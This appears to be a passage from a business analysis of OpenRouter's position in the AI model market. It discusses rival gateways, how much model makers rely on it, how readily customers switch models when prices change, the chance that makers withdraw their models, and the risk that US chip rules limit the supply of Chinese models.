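Self-hosting rarely saves a small customer money. If it takes five hours of an engineer's time each month at $100 an hour, plus $50 for a server, it costs $550 a month. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee comes to the same amount on $10,000 of inference, so self-hosting saves money only above that level. If the customer uses its own provider keys, OpenRouter's free monthly allowance raises the break-even point to $36,000.

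Vercel is a more direct threat because it runs the gateway for the customer and adds no markup. Vercel and Cloudflare can use their gateways to sell their other services. Ramp can do the same with Router.com, which it launched on the day of the OpenRouter announcement, as Forrester points out. Ramp can put AI spending next to its customers' other bills, much as Stripe hopes to do.

OpenRouter has many smaller rivals. Merge, whose software connects business applications, launched a gateway in March 2026. According to Marks, its customers include OpenAI, Mistral, Dropbox and Perplexity. The Next Web also lists Switchboard, Concentrate AI and Requesty.

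OpenRouter still offers more models than most of these services, and new models often appear there first. This gives developers good reason to keep an account, but they can send routine work through a free competitor.

### How much model makers depend on OpenRouter

Anthropic received 28% of spending on OpenRouter in September and OpenAI received 27%, according to CLSA. CLSA puts total spending at $1.5 billion a year, so each company would be selling a little over $400 million a year through OpenRouter. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so OpenRouter would account for about 3% of even that older figure. If spending on OpenRouter were three times CLSA's estimate, the share would be only 9%.

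OpenRouter is more important to model makers with few foreign customers of their own. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had 10.5% of spending on OpenRouter in late September, which would be about $160 million a year at that rate. Through OpenRouter, it could reach foreign customers without first building a sales team in each country.

But not all of that money goes to Z.ai, because other providers can sell its open-weight models without paying it for each request. DeepSeek has the same problem. Its two leading models averaged about 11.5 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. According to Vantage, DeepSeek's own service handled 6.2 trillion tokens on 27 November, so other providers probably ran nearly half of the traffic.

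New model makers can use OpenRouter to find testers quickly. Ox Alpha, a free model, handled 11.6 trillion tokens in its first three days, enough to tie for first place that week. A maker learns a lot from that much use, even if it earns nothing. But many of those users come only because the model is free and may leave when the maker starts charging.

### Does easy switching force prices down?

Because developers can replace a model so easily on OpenRouter, it should be hard for any maker to charge much more than its rivals.

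OpenAI's discounts on two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, in July and August 2026 are good evidence that OpenRouter's customers switch models when prices change. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Most of the gain came from other makers' models, and nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it. If Luna's discount was about 80%, like its list-price cut that July, spending on it rose about 2.8-fold. A rival that kept its prices the same would have lost business within days.

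Price cuts help model makers less as a group. EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's price elasticity, a measure of how strongly use responds to price, fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of 1, customers buy just enough extra tokens after a price cut to keep their total spending the same, so by the fourth quarter lower prices were adding little to total sales.

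The case that makers of the best models can still charge a premium looked simpler a year ago. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, argued that closed models had kept their pricing power, since open-weight models had only 22% to 25% of OpenRouter's tokens despite being 10 to 100 times cheaper. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that open-weight models' share stayed below 30% for much of 2025, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores.

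That evidence is out of date. In a 2026 snapshot, Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens. Many customers were evidently willing to switch once cheaper models were good enough for their work, particularly for agents that read a lot of text.

But most spending still goes to closed models. American makers had 70% of it in September, despite prices about five times as high. Their sales through OpenRouter also grew roughly fourfold between January and September on CLSA's figures, even as their share fell. Anthropic was also able to raise prices at the top of its range, launching Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to Tunguz (2026).

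Demirer and colleagues' data help explain why. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, the model mostly drew users from older Sonnet models, which suggests that many of Anthropic's customers weren't comparing it closely with other makers' models. Closed models also rarely changed price. Weighted by use, about 0.9% did in a given week, compared with 10.5% of open-weight models, whose providers compete to sell the same model.

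Easy switching therefore seems to have weakened pricing power mostly for cheap and mid-range models. OpenAI can't charge the contract-summary firm much extra for routine leases if a cheaper model summarizes them just as well, but it can charge more for a difficult lease if its model prevents an expensive mistake.

OpenRouter speeds up this competition more than it causes it. The cheap models would exist without OpenRouter, and developers could reach them through Vercel or Amazon. Most of the big model makers' customers also buy outside OpenRouter, where switching is slower.

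### Could a model maker refuse to sell through OpenRouter?

A model maker can't keep a published open-weight model off OpenRouter, because any provider with enough chips can run it, subject to its licence. But providers need the maker's permission to sell a closed model, so if Anthropic wanted Claude off OpenRouter, it could stop supplying OpenRouter and try to make Amazon and Google do the same.

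OpenAI has already limited resale of its models. In 2025 OpenRouter's customers could use OpenAI's o3 model only with their own OpenAI API keys. OpenRouter still passed on the requests, but OpenAI billed each customer directly.

Anthropic went further in June 2025, when it cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a coding app, had relied on. It gave less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The case shows how quickly a supplier can act when a customer might change owners, although Stripe is a less worrying owner for a model maker because it has no competing model.

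A large model maker would probably lose more than it gained by leaving OpenRouter entirely. It normally receives its own price for tokens sold there, because the customer pays OpenRouter's fee on top. If it left, loyal customers would open direct accounts, but others would pick another model from OpenRouter's list. In return, the maker would learn more about its customers, and fewer of them would see its rivals' prices.

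Partial limits are more likely. A maker could again require customers to use their own keys, release new models on its own API first, or give OpenRouter less capacity when chips are scarce. The contract-summary firm can protect itself by keeping a direct account with the maker of any closed model it can't easily replace.

### What if cheap Chinese models become scarce?

OpenRouter's customers depend on a steady supply of Chinese models, and US chip policy could interrupt it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese model makers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that if Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects to take a year or more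 between major models, twice as long as now.

American and European providers can keep running the models already published, as the rule targets computing power for Chinese companies, not other companies' use of Chinese models. Customers who rely on the Chinese makers' own services are more exposed. If those makers ran short of chips, they might raise prices or limit use, and other providers might charge more for the same models. DeepSeek, Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu together handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens on 27 November, according to Vantage.

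The longer-term risk is that new models come out more slowly. Old models keep working, but OpenRouter customers tend to switch to newer ones quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models in December 2025 had all come out since February of that year. If Chinese makers fell a year behind, developers might return to American models for coding and other hard tasks, and use Chinese ones only for simple work. Chinese makers could respond by publishing more of their models, so that foreign providers supply the chips needed to run them.

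A shortage would hurt OpenRouter less than one might expect from its token counts, because Chinese models account for only about 30% of spending. If customers switched to American models at five times the price, OpenRouter would earn more in fees as long as those customers bought more than a fifth as many tokens. But if the contract-summary firm now spends $200 a month on a Chinese model for routine leases, it would pay $1,000 for the same work.
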